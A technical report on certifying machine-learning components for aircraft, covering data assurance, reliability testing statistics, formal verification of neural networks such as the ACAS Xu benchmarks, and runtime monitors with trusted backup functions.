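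Two properties determine whether the data suit the operational design domain. Completeness means the data cover the whole domain. The applicant can measure it by dividing the domain into blocks and calculating the share of possible blocks that contain enough examples. Representativeness means conditions appear in the data in the same proportions as in operation. For a single parameter such as altitude, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions in the data and in operation. If 40% of the images but only 25% of real approaches come from below 300 metres, the gap at that height is 15 percentage points.

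Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one approach in a thousand is to a runway partly covered by snow, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten of them, probably too few to learn from. Adding 990 more makes the set more complete, but snow now appears in 9% of the images. Overall accuracy measured on this set would no longer predict accuracy in service unless the team corrected for the change.

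Images are harder to assess than altitudes because nobody can list every possible background. The first Daedalean study proposed using a function that estimates how likely a data set is to belong to the intended domain. The function must give high values to sets from inside the domain and low values to sets from outside it, and testing this requires no image labels. It can detect that the data look unusual, but an engineer still has to work out what is missing.

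EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to find practical methods for learning assurance. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out, and EASA (2024) said that the findings would support its rulemaking. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether data are complete and representative, but Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that it found no tool that could isolate even some of them. Methods for numerical tables and images gave useful hints that experts had to interpret, while the experiments on speech data produced nothing helpful. An assessor should therefore be wary of a single "completeness score".

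Representative data must include the people who will use the system. EASA gives the example of accents in speech recognition, and one of the MLEAP use cases was transcribing air traffic control instructions spoken in English with French, Chinese and other accents. A fully qualified controller may get poor results because few people who speak like them contributed to the training data, and instruction in using the system would not fix that.

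### Keeping the test data separate

A test measures performance on new data only if the test data was not used to develop the model. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the training or validation sets, although it may tolerate some overlap in less critical applications. Most of the test set should be real data, with synthetic data for conditions that are hard to record, such as flight at an aircraft's limits.

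The training, validation and test sets can be too similar even if they have no images in common. Consecutive frames from a video of one landing are nearly identical, so if a team distributes them at random among the three sets, the network will have been trained on near-copies of almost every test image. It is safer to divide the data by flight, or by airport if the detector has to work at airports that aren't in its training data. An assessor should ask how the team split the data as well as whether any image appears in more than one set.

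Repeated use can also spoil a test set. If developers test a model, change it to correct the errors they find and retest it on the same images, they gradually fit it to the test. EASA warns that they may then need a new independent test set. Because a new set is expensive, developers will be tempted to keep using the old one, so the assessor needs a record of every time the team looked at the results.

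If an applicant uses a model from another company or an open-source project, EASA would let it use the supplier's documents as evidence for some training steps. The applicant must still prepare its own test data and show that the model's original intended use and domain match the new ones. If the supplier trained the model on images from the internet and won't say which, the applicant may be unable to rule out that the training data included some of the applicant's test images.

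### Training and generalisation

The applicant records the type of model, the learning algorithm, the settings, the starting values and how the error fell during training. It must also show that repeating the training would give much the same result. If the applicant relies on the training software as part of its evidence, it must qualify that software. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on the software as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. This is sensible because training tools are large and change often.

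The most common failure is overfitting, when a model learns accidental details of its training data and does worse on anything new. Generalisation is the ability to avoid this. EASA measures it by the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. The applicant should give a bound on the gap in the form

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ.

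If ε and δ are both 0.01, for example, there is at least a 99% probability that the gap is less than one percentage point. This probability is over the random draw of the training set.

Statistical learning theory offers a way to calculate such a bound before the model flies. One version that EASA quotes is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. If N is one million, d is 10,000 and δ is 0.01, the bound is about 0.23. A model that makes errors on 1% of its training images could then have an error rate of up to 24% in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion images.

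The first Daedalean study concluded that generalisation bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. Four years later, MLEAP similarly found that bounds for deep networks were inconclusive, although some were precise for networks of moderate size. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some measures used to predict generalisation improve as generalisation gets worse.

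Applicants can instead estimate the error from a large independent test set, which works however complicated the model is. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many tests they can run. Both methods assume that conditions in operation resemble those in the data. If the airline starts flying to airports with a different style of runway marking, the calculated bound no longer applies.

### Verifying the trained model

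The team then tests the trained model against its requirements, using the test set. EASA also asks for coverage of every pair of parameters in the operational design domain. If eight parameters are each divided into ten intervals, the 28 pairs give 2,800 combinations to cover, compared with 100 million for all eight parameters together. Covering only pairs makes testing feasible, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as a low sun, a wet runway and a shallow approach.

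Stability means that small, ordinary changes have only small effects. For a trained model, the applicant can require that the output changes by less than a set amount whenever a disturbance such as sensor noise changes the input by less than another set amount. The learning algorithm should also be stable, which a team can check by training several times with different starting values, or with a few examples replaced, and comparing the results. If one run in five produces a much worse model, the better results from the other runs may be partly due to luck.

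EASA defines robustness as acceptable performance in adverse conditions. One way to measure it is the error rate on a separate set of difficult cases, such as images with snow or fog, with a maximum that the applicant sets in advance. The tests should also include inputs from outside the domain and "adversarial" inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. International standards tend to use "robustness" for both properties, so an assessor comparing documents has to check which one a result refers to.

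MLEAP concluded that statistical tests suit most of these properties but require a lot of well-prepared data. Mathematical methods can give stronger guarantees, but these usually cover only inputs close to a particular example. Trials of the working system are the most practical method, but they provide less confidence and may suit only less critical uses. The consortium recommends combining the methods.

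### How conversion can change the model

A network trained on powerful computers usually has to be changed before it can run on flight hardware, and each change can alter its output. Engineers remove the parts needed only for training, convert the network to another format, often store its numbers with fewer digits, and compile it for the aircraft's processor.

Even the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real processors keep many more digits, but a network may perform millions of such operations, so small rounding errors can accumulate.

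*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) says that conversion preserves a model's semantics if the installed model still meets every requirement that the trained model met. The paper distinguishes four levels of description. The first gives only the mathematics, the second adds the number format, and the third adds the exact order of operations. The fourth also specifies how the hardware carries out those operations, so that every bit of the output should match.

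An exact match between the trained and installed models is the simplest to defend, but it can be difficult and expensive to achieve, and the alternative is to reserve a margin for the difference. If the trained model's largest error is 0.55 and conversion changes no output by more than 0.01, the installed model's largest error cannot exceed 0.56. Valot, Fabre and colleagues derive similar rules for other measures. For an earlier version of the weight estimator, their strictest requirement allowed the output to change by at most 0.008, compared with a mean error of 0.053. They then tried several number formats on 4,288 samples.

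| Number format | Largest change in output | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit "bfloat" | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

Three of these formats use 16 bits and one of them fails, so an assessor learns very little from a statement that the model "runs in 16 bits". The bfloat format covers a wide range of values but keeps fewer significant digits than ordinary 16-bit floating point.

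In the 2026 version, the team changed the network to suit the hardware. The original used exponential functions, which take a lot of computing, and functions with no upper limit, which could produce numbers too large for the processor. The team replaced both with simpler functions that keep values between 0 and 1. This created a different model, so its accuracy has to be checked again and it may need more training. EASA treats such changes as part of training so that the applicant can't hide them among routine installation work.

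The team then required the installed network to give exactly the same outputs as the trained one. It tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. A stricter compiler setting restored the match.

Large image networks are harder because they often need special processors called accelerators. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, explain that a standard machine-learning compiler makes so many transformations that engineers struggle to trace them. They wrote a replacement that saves the result of each step for inspection, and used it to run a small image-recognition network in a simulator. The accelerator works largely with 8-bit numbers, so it may not be able to match the original model exactly. EASA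 expects to need new guidance for graphics processors, whose timing can vary in ways that existing hardware standards don't cover.

### Verifying the installed model

The applicant repeats the tests on the converted model, then runs it on the actual flight computer with the sensors it will use. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that separate checks of the software and hardware can't show that the installed model matches the trained one, so the two have to be compared after integration. Valot, Fabre and colleagues add that the original test set may not be the best one for this purpose, because its examples represent normal operation and rounding errors may be worst at unusual values.

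The 2026 weight estimator had 2,110 test samples, more than the 1,811 that its developers calculated they needed.

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| The same, at the upper end of the 99% confidence interval | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the estimates explain | Above 80% | 84.9% |
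| The same, at the lower end of the 99% confidence interval | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |
| Change in output after the smallest possible change in the inputs | Below 0.001 | Met in the two main number formats |

These results are good, and the published method is clear enough for another applicant to copy. For a five-tonne helicopter, a mean error of 1.9% is 95 kg, roughly the weight of one passenger with a bag. But the requirements limit the average error, not the largest, and in the earlier version the largest error was about ten times the mean. The confidence interval gives little information about such extremes, and it is valid only if the samples are independent and resemble future flights.

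This could become a problem if the estimate feeds a terrain warning system, one of the uses Airbus Helicopters has in mind. The system would give a warning, or not give one, without showing the pilot the weight it used. Even an experienced pilot would then be unlikely to notice a bad estimate, so the evidence on the model has to be strong enough without relying on the pilot to catch its errors. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues assumed that the function would need assurance level C, but no authority has approved it at that level.

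### Whether a good process shows that the model is safe

The FAA's complaint that the draft industry standard concentrates on the development process is partly justified. A team could follow every step, keep perfect records and still produce a network that too often fails to detect a runway.

Defenders of the process-based approach can answer that it already includes measurements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a standard that requires the team to verify the trained model's performance and show that it is preserved after installation.

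Another argument for examining the development process is that test results can hide some errors. Consistently wrong labels, near-copies of training images in the test set and repeated tuning against the same test all make a poor model score well. An assessor can find these problems only by examining how the team worked. Christensen and colleagues add that no finite test set can establish correct behaviour over a large range of inputs, which is a reason not to rely on test scores alone.

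Both sides are right about different claims. Good records make a measured error rate of one in a thousand credible, but that rate is still too high for a function that allows only one in a million.

The runway-sign classifier reached level C with two networks of different design, so the result depended on the system's architecture as well as on careful training. The work was a research demonstration and doesn't establish how often the classifier would fail in service.

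There is also no agreed amount of evidence for each assurance level. Agogino and colleagues list what an applicant needs to provide on requirements, data, performance and implementation, but explicitly leave open how much is enough. Military applicants also have to adapt a civil process. De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, of Airbus Defence and Space, have begun to examine this with example systems, starting with requirements and architecture.

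No published study seems to compare the failure rates of models built with and without full learning assurance. Until one does, applicants could test the process directly. For example, they could ask an outsider to mislabel 1% of the images or slip some training flights into the test set, then see whether the reviewers notice. If the reviewers miss these errors, their approval of the real data is much weaker evidence that the data are sound.

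## How many tests are needed to support a claimed failure rate

An applicant with sound data and a well-trained network must still measure how often the network fails. The lower the permitted failure rate, the more tests this takes, and no fleet could fly enough tests for the most severe failure conditions.

### From a test score to a failure rate

A test score usually counts errors per image, while the safety assessment needs failures per flight hour. EASA suggests converting one to the other in steps. The applicant lists the ways the model can fail, chooses a measure for each, and adds a margin for the difference between testing and operation. Engineers then work out how the conventional software around the model changes the result, since smoothing over several frames can remove an isolated error.

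If a runway detector produces a dangerously wrong glide path on one landing in 100,000 and the average flight lasts two hours, the failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is within the target for a major failure condition. But an applicant can't calculate the rate per landing from a score per image without knowing how large an error must be, and how long it must last, to be dangerous.

*The missing link* (2021) deals with this problem in automated driving. Misplacing an oncoming vehicle in one frame may do no harm, but repeated errors can lead the car to misjudge that vehicle's speed and make a dangerous left turn. The paper therefore adds a formula, which can change with the conditions, that links the error rate per frame to the probability of a harmful sequence. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found situations where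 the network's prediction error was large enough to look unsafe but did not make the whole system fail.

A score may also cover only part of the task. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), the best networks located the corners of a runway to within a pixel on average. The researchers had already cropped each image around the runway, so the score does not include the chance of failing to find the runway.

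### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate that would make such a clean record only 5% likely, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the 95% means that software worse than the bound had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the software has a 95% probability of being better than the bound, which would also require an assumption about how good the software was likely to be before testing.

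For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials. The table assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Claimed failure rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one aircraft | Years for a fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1 million | 10,000 |

Any failure makes the bound worse. It rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

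An airline could gather enough evidence to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ by fitting cameras to 100 aircraft, running the detector for a year without connecting it to the aircraft's other systems, and comparing its output with each aircraft's recorded position. Tests before the system enters service can't support a rate of 10⁻⁷, which is consistent with EASA's decision to stop at level C for now.

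Pilots can't make up for missing tests with their own experience. If a detector fails dangerously on one landing in 10,000, a pilot who makes 300 landings a year will see a dangerous failure about once every 33 years. After ten years without seeing one, a qualified pilot with no knowledge of machine learning could reasonably conclude that the detector never fails.

### Why testing cannot show the lowest rates

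Two papers from 1993 made the classic case against demonstrating very low failure rates by testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight may be at most 10⁻⁹. At that rate, testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A flight-control computer handles about ten inputs a second, so its probability of failure per input would have to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

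Engineers normally fix each fault they find, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement in six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing tends to reveal the faults that often cause failures first, and the remaining faults rarely cause them.

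They also found that, for an assessor with no prior opinion, t hours without a failure give an even chance of another t hours without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion already observed. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would shorten the test, but the assessor needs grounds for it. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, their formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2) for n successes in n projects, gives a probability of 11/12 that it will succeed again, which is far too low to justify such a belief.

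The argument has held up well, but it is weaker for systems that act only on demand. The target for a safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was one failure in 10,000 demands, and according to Salako and Zhao, showing this with 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed numerical limit, because what testing can support depends on the system and the evidence. They added that fast computers had made very long simulated tests possible.

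Conservative Bayesian inference is a more careful way to use prior evidence. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Earlier versions assumed a test without failures. Because AI systems do fail in operation, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended the method to allow for failures and applied it to autonomous vehicles. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. These methods make it harder to overstate a result, but long testing is still needed when there is little other evidence. Designers more often add a monitor or a backup so that the network itself can meet a less strict failure-rate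 requirement.

### Why camera frames are not independent trials

A camera that takes ten frames a second records 600 images in the last minute of an approach. These should not be counted as 600 independent trials, because misses within one approach can be correlated. Suppose the network misses the runway in 1% of images, and the system fails if it misses ten frames in a row during one approach. The probability of missing ten given frames is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, if the misses are independent, but 10⁻² if they are fully correlated, for example because glare hides the runway throughout.

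Failures on successive frames are usually partly correlated. Salako and Zhao model this with one extra parameter, λ, the probability that another failure follows a failure. If the probability of a miss on the first frame is 0.01, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × λ⁹. This is about 0.002% if λ is 0.5, and 0.4% if λ is 0.9. Applicants can estimate λ only from sequences of frames, so they need to test on video as well as on separate images.

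Even a whole landing approach may not count as an independent trial. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* divided its data by runway because images of the same runway were too similar. Its validation set had 1,458 images of five runways. If a detector got every image right, 3/n would give an upper bound of 0.2% on its error rate per image. But an airline that flies to other airports needs to know how often the detector fails on a new runway, and the validation set provides only five trials of that. 3/n is too rough for so few trials, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives an upper bound of 45%.

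When test results are correlated, more testing can add almost no evidence. Salako and Zhao show that, in the extreme case, a system that fails more than once in 10,000 demands could have up to a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run. In their conservative analysis, an assessor who suspects even a little correlation becomes more confident at first, but then less confident as the record without failures grows. A very long record without failures could also mean that the tests were too easy or that the checking program missed failures. Their analysis describes a worst case, but assessors should still ask for varied tests and for proof that the checking program catches deliberately planted errors.

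### Generalisation bounds

The generalisation gap is the difference between a network's error on its training data (the in-sample error) and its error in operation (the out-of-sample error). The bound based on the VC dimension, d, is loose for large networks because it has to hold for every function the network design could represent, including functions that merely memorise the training images, even though training may never produce one. When d equals the number of training examples, the formula that EASA quotes allows a gap of about 0.83, so a network with a perfect training score could still be wrong on about 83% of new images.

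A separate test set gives a much tighter bound because it concerns only the one model that training produced. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|test error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of independent test examples. With a million of them and 99% confidence, ε is about 0.0016. For the example in the previous section, a million training images gave a gap of 0.23. EASA also wants applicants to check any theoretical bound against the test set.

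Hoeffding's inequality is inefficient for rare failures because it has to hold for any error rate. Reducing the margin ε to 10⁻⁵ would take about 26 billion examples, whereas the zero-failure rule needs about 460,000 trials without a failure to put an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate at the same confidence.

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) enlarge the box that the network draws around a runway until it should contain the whole runway at a chosen level of risk. This gives the rest of the system a useful measure of uncertainty, but very low risk levels again need a lot of data. For a risk of one in 100,000, the standard method needs about 100,000 calibration images just to produce a box of finite size.

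### A sign detector, from safety target to test set

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the whole calculation for a system that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. A neural network examines camera images, and the system warns the crew if they are approaching a restricted area. The crew are still expected to see the sign themselves, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition. The safety analysis allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

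The detector has time to examine 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Treating the images as independent, Pai uses the binomial distribution:

P(failure) = the sum, for m from 7 to 12, of C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ,

where p is the probability of a miss in one image and C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images from 12. The result equals the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one sign image in ten could thus be good enough for a system that misses fewer than one sign in 5,000.

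Pai then uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how large the test set must be. The tolerance is half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, or 0.012, and the permitted probability of exceeding it is 0.001. This requires at least 26,393 independent samples.

The binomial model's weak point, as Pai acknowledges, is its assumption that the 12 images are independent, since they come from one camera within a few seconds. If dirt on a sign made the network miss it in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would also be the failure rate per sign, 500 times the target. Pai argues that the model only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on realistic, correlated sequences. That is reasonable as long as they test the requirement for the whole detector as well as the one for single images. Under the zero-failure rule, testing the whole detector directly would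 require 15,000 independent encounters with signs without a failure.

The method is still an advance, because it gives a reason for the accuracy required of the network. But it covers only missed signs, and Pai notes that leaving out false alarms and wrong classifications makes the requirements too optimistic. The target is also among the easiest in aviation, and a more severe failure condition would require far more data.

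### What simulation can add

Simulation can supply the number of test hours needed. Ten thousand computers, each running ten times faster than real time, could simulate 30 million flight hours in under two weeks. The simulator also records the aircraft's true position, so a program can check every answer. Engineers can include conditions that would be dangerous or expensive to fly in.

Engineers can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) expressed the requirements for a landing as formal rules and searched the X-Plane flight simulator for starting conditions that broke them. Some of those conditions made the vision program's output unreasonable. Such a search is good at finding weaknesses, but its results don't directly measure the failure rate because it deliberately favours difficult cases. To estimate the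 rate, engineers have to sample simulated flight conditions in the proportions expected in service.

The harder problem is making sure the simulator is accurate. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2011 that once simulated tests become very long, doubts about the test equipment and the checking program limit what can be concluded from them. For example, if the simulator doesn't draw raindrops on the lens, even a billion simulated landings can't test how the system handles them.

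*LARD 2.0* (2026) offers a partial check for runway images. It compares detectors trained on images from one generator, from all generators but one, and from all of them, to measure how much the choice of generators affects performance on other images. If a detector does badly on images from a generator left out of its training, it has probably learned quirks of the others. But good results on every generator's images don't rule out an omission that all the generators share.

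A stronger check is to fly real approaches, recreate each one in the simulator with the same position and lighting, and compare the network's outputs for the real and simulated images. Looking realistic to people is not enough, because a network may react to details that people ignore. EASA prefers real test data but makes an exception when a network replaces an existing detailed model, since that model can supply the correct answers.

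The zero-failure rule also limits this comparison. If the network behaves the same way in 300 real approaches and their simulated copies, the 95% upper bound on disagreement is 1% of approaches. Knowledge of optics and camera noise may justify more confidence. But millions of simulated landings won't reveal a failure that occurs only in the real world, so the evidence against such a failure comes from the 300 real approaches.

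## Mathematical proof, monitors and backup systems

An applicant that cannot run enough tests can support its safety claim by proving mathematically that the network never breaks a certain rule, fitting a monitor that catches bad inputs or outputs, or providing a backup that does not rely on the network. A literature review cited by Christensen, Stefani and colleagues found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality, so applicants will probably have to combine methods.

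### What a verifier can prove

A property of a network consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set. For example, the network must still report a runway if each pixel of a particular image changes by at most 1%. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for the whole set or to find a counterexample, which is an input that breaks it. It may run out of time before doing either. Unlike a test of a single input, a proof covers the whole set, including inputs that nobody would think to test.

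Suppose a small network takes one number, x, between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two results. The property to be proved is that the sum never exceeds 1. A verifier might start by working out the range of each unit separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so these ranges alone only show that the sum can't exceed 2. The verifier then splits the inputs at 0. In each half, one unit always outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1, which proves the property. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, so a good verifier has to find a proof with few splits.

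### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Its table of turn advisories exceeds 2 GB even after engineers shrank it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer may have only 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space. These networks are part of an early research prototype, not the system the industry standards define.

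The prototype has 45 networks of 300 units each. Each network's five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score. One property is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. Engineers can state this rule exactly, because every input is a physical quantity.

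In 2017 Katz and colleagues used these networks to demonstrate Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for deep networks. They checked ten properties, but some of the checks took days and others never finished. The networks have since become a standard benchmark, with 186 combinations of network and property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes each. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, where a network trained on the collision-avoidance table broke a rule that engineers had written for it.

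Even a full set of proofs about individual outputs would not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because that depends on a series of advisories. In 2022 Bak and Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft and found encounters that ended in a collision, even when they assumed perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight.

### What verifiers can handle now

The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, and the table gives some of its results.

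| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for whole ranges of encounters | 186 of 186 settled |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | Limited effect of sensor errors; consistent response to changes in the readings; output within an expected range | 62 of 62 settled |
| Medium-sized image classifier | 3.6 million | No change of class after small changes to a given image | 178 of 200 settled |
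| Large image classifier | 138 million | The same, with changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 settled |

Collins Aerospace supplied the component-life networks, which predict when a part such as a bearing will wear out. These networks show that proof can already be useful for aviation functions with numerical inputs. The large image classifier is over 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but its proofs cover only 18 images and slight variations of them. Problems can also be hard for reasons other than network size. The best tool settled only 38 of the 60 problems in a set that included many hard ones.

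Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner did so once. The runner-up had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Some wrong answers may have gone unnoticed. On small vision transformers, another type of image network, one tool reported 200 proofs out of 200, while no other tool reported more than 123. The designers of that benchmark had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect.

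An applicant that wanted to replace tests with such a tool would have to qualify it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that another program can check. That would make qualification much easier, because the checker could be much simpler than the verifier. The applicant would also have to account for rounding on the flight computer, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic.

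### Why nobody can prove that a detector finds every runway

A verifier cannot prove that a network detects every runway, because it would need a formula for the set of inputs that includes every image of a runway and excludes everything else. Nobody can write that formula, just as nobody can turn "locate the runway" into rules about pixels.

Engineers can only prove narrow properties of a network, usually that small changes to one image don't alter its output. Such a proof doesn't cover images from other airports. It can also hold when the output is wrong, for example when the network misses a runway in the original image and in every slightly changed version.

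*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with changes in the camera's viewpoint, which are more relevant to flight than random changes to pixels. To keep the problem manageable, the researchers shrank the runway images to 32 × 32 pixels. They left out runways that covered between 1 and 25 pixels, and chose verification cases only from images that the network already classified correctly. These choices are reasonable for research, but they exclude the distant, barely visible runways that would worry an assessor most. In one of the competition's benchmarks, for an indoor robot, the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

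Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the network. One benchmark does this for an aircraft taxiing along a taxiway. Two inputs give the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and two more vary the surroundings. The generator turns these four numbers into an image, which a second network uses to steer. Several tools settled all 60 questions about whether the steering stayed close to a simple formula, proving that it did in 59. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce from the stated inputs. As with simulation, whether the results apply to a real taxiway depends on how realistic the generated images are.

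### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor has to detect, during the flight, when the network may be wrong, without having to show that the network is always right. The simplest kind checks whether the aircraft is still inside the operational design domain. This is easy for quantities that the aircraft measures, such as altitude and distance, but a monitor should also reject impossible or untested combinations of them.

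Christensen, Köster and colleagues build such a check from recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a score function that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition x, the program combines the scores α₁ to α_N from all N recorded points:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If two recorded points give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give almost 0, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The program accepts the condition if the total reaches a threshold. Engineers use separate data to set the threshold so that the program wrongly rejects no more than a chosen share of normal conditions.

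Images are harder to monitor because no instrument measures how unusual a background is. A second neural network could learn to recognise unusual images, but Christensen, Köster and colleagues decided against learned detectors. Such a detector would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain. It also wouldn't catch every error, since networks make mistakes on ordinary images too.

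### Checking the output

A monitor can instead check whether the output makes sense. *LARD 2.0* describes one landing system that borrows a method from satellite navigation, in which a receiver uses spare measurements to detect a faulty one. The aircraft's position and orientation together have six unknowns. The four corners of a runway of known size give eight image coordinates, two more than necessary, so a program can check whether they all fit one position and orientation. If the network misplaces one corner, the coordinates usually won't fit.

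The check is much weaker when the errors are consistent with one another. If the network shifts all four corners to the left by certain amounts, they may fit the view from an aircraft 40 metres from its true position. The same happens if the network detects the corners of an identical parallel runway instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that geometric checks also do not monitor the network's internal features. It proposes examining those features, but acknowledges that a deep network's decisions still cannot be fully explained.

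### Switching to a trusted function

The standards body ASTM International has published a general design for systems that monitor an untrusted function and replace it when necessary. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls this run-time assurance. The untrusted part can be a neural network, or any other function whose developers have not followed accepted assurance practices. Four trusted parts surround it:

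- an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency;
- a safety monitor, which watches the untrusted function or its effect on the aircraft;
- a switch, which selects the output that the aircraft will use;
- one or more recovery functions, which keep the aircraft safe after the switch.

These four parts must meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment requires. They can be conventional software, so a team can develop them under DO-178C.

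The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a dangerous state. Suppose a drone must stay at least 30 metres above the ground and is descending at 10 metres per second. If the monitor and switch take half a second, the drone loses 5 metres before the recovery begins. If it loses another 15 metres while pulling up, the monitor must trigger at 50 metres or higher. The system protects the drone only in conditions that both the monitor and the recovery function cover, so even a monitor that works everywhere is of little use over a valley missing from the recovery function's terrain map.

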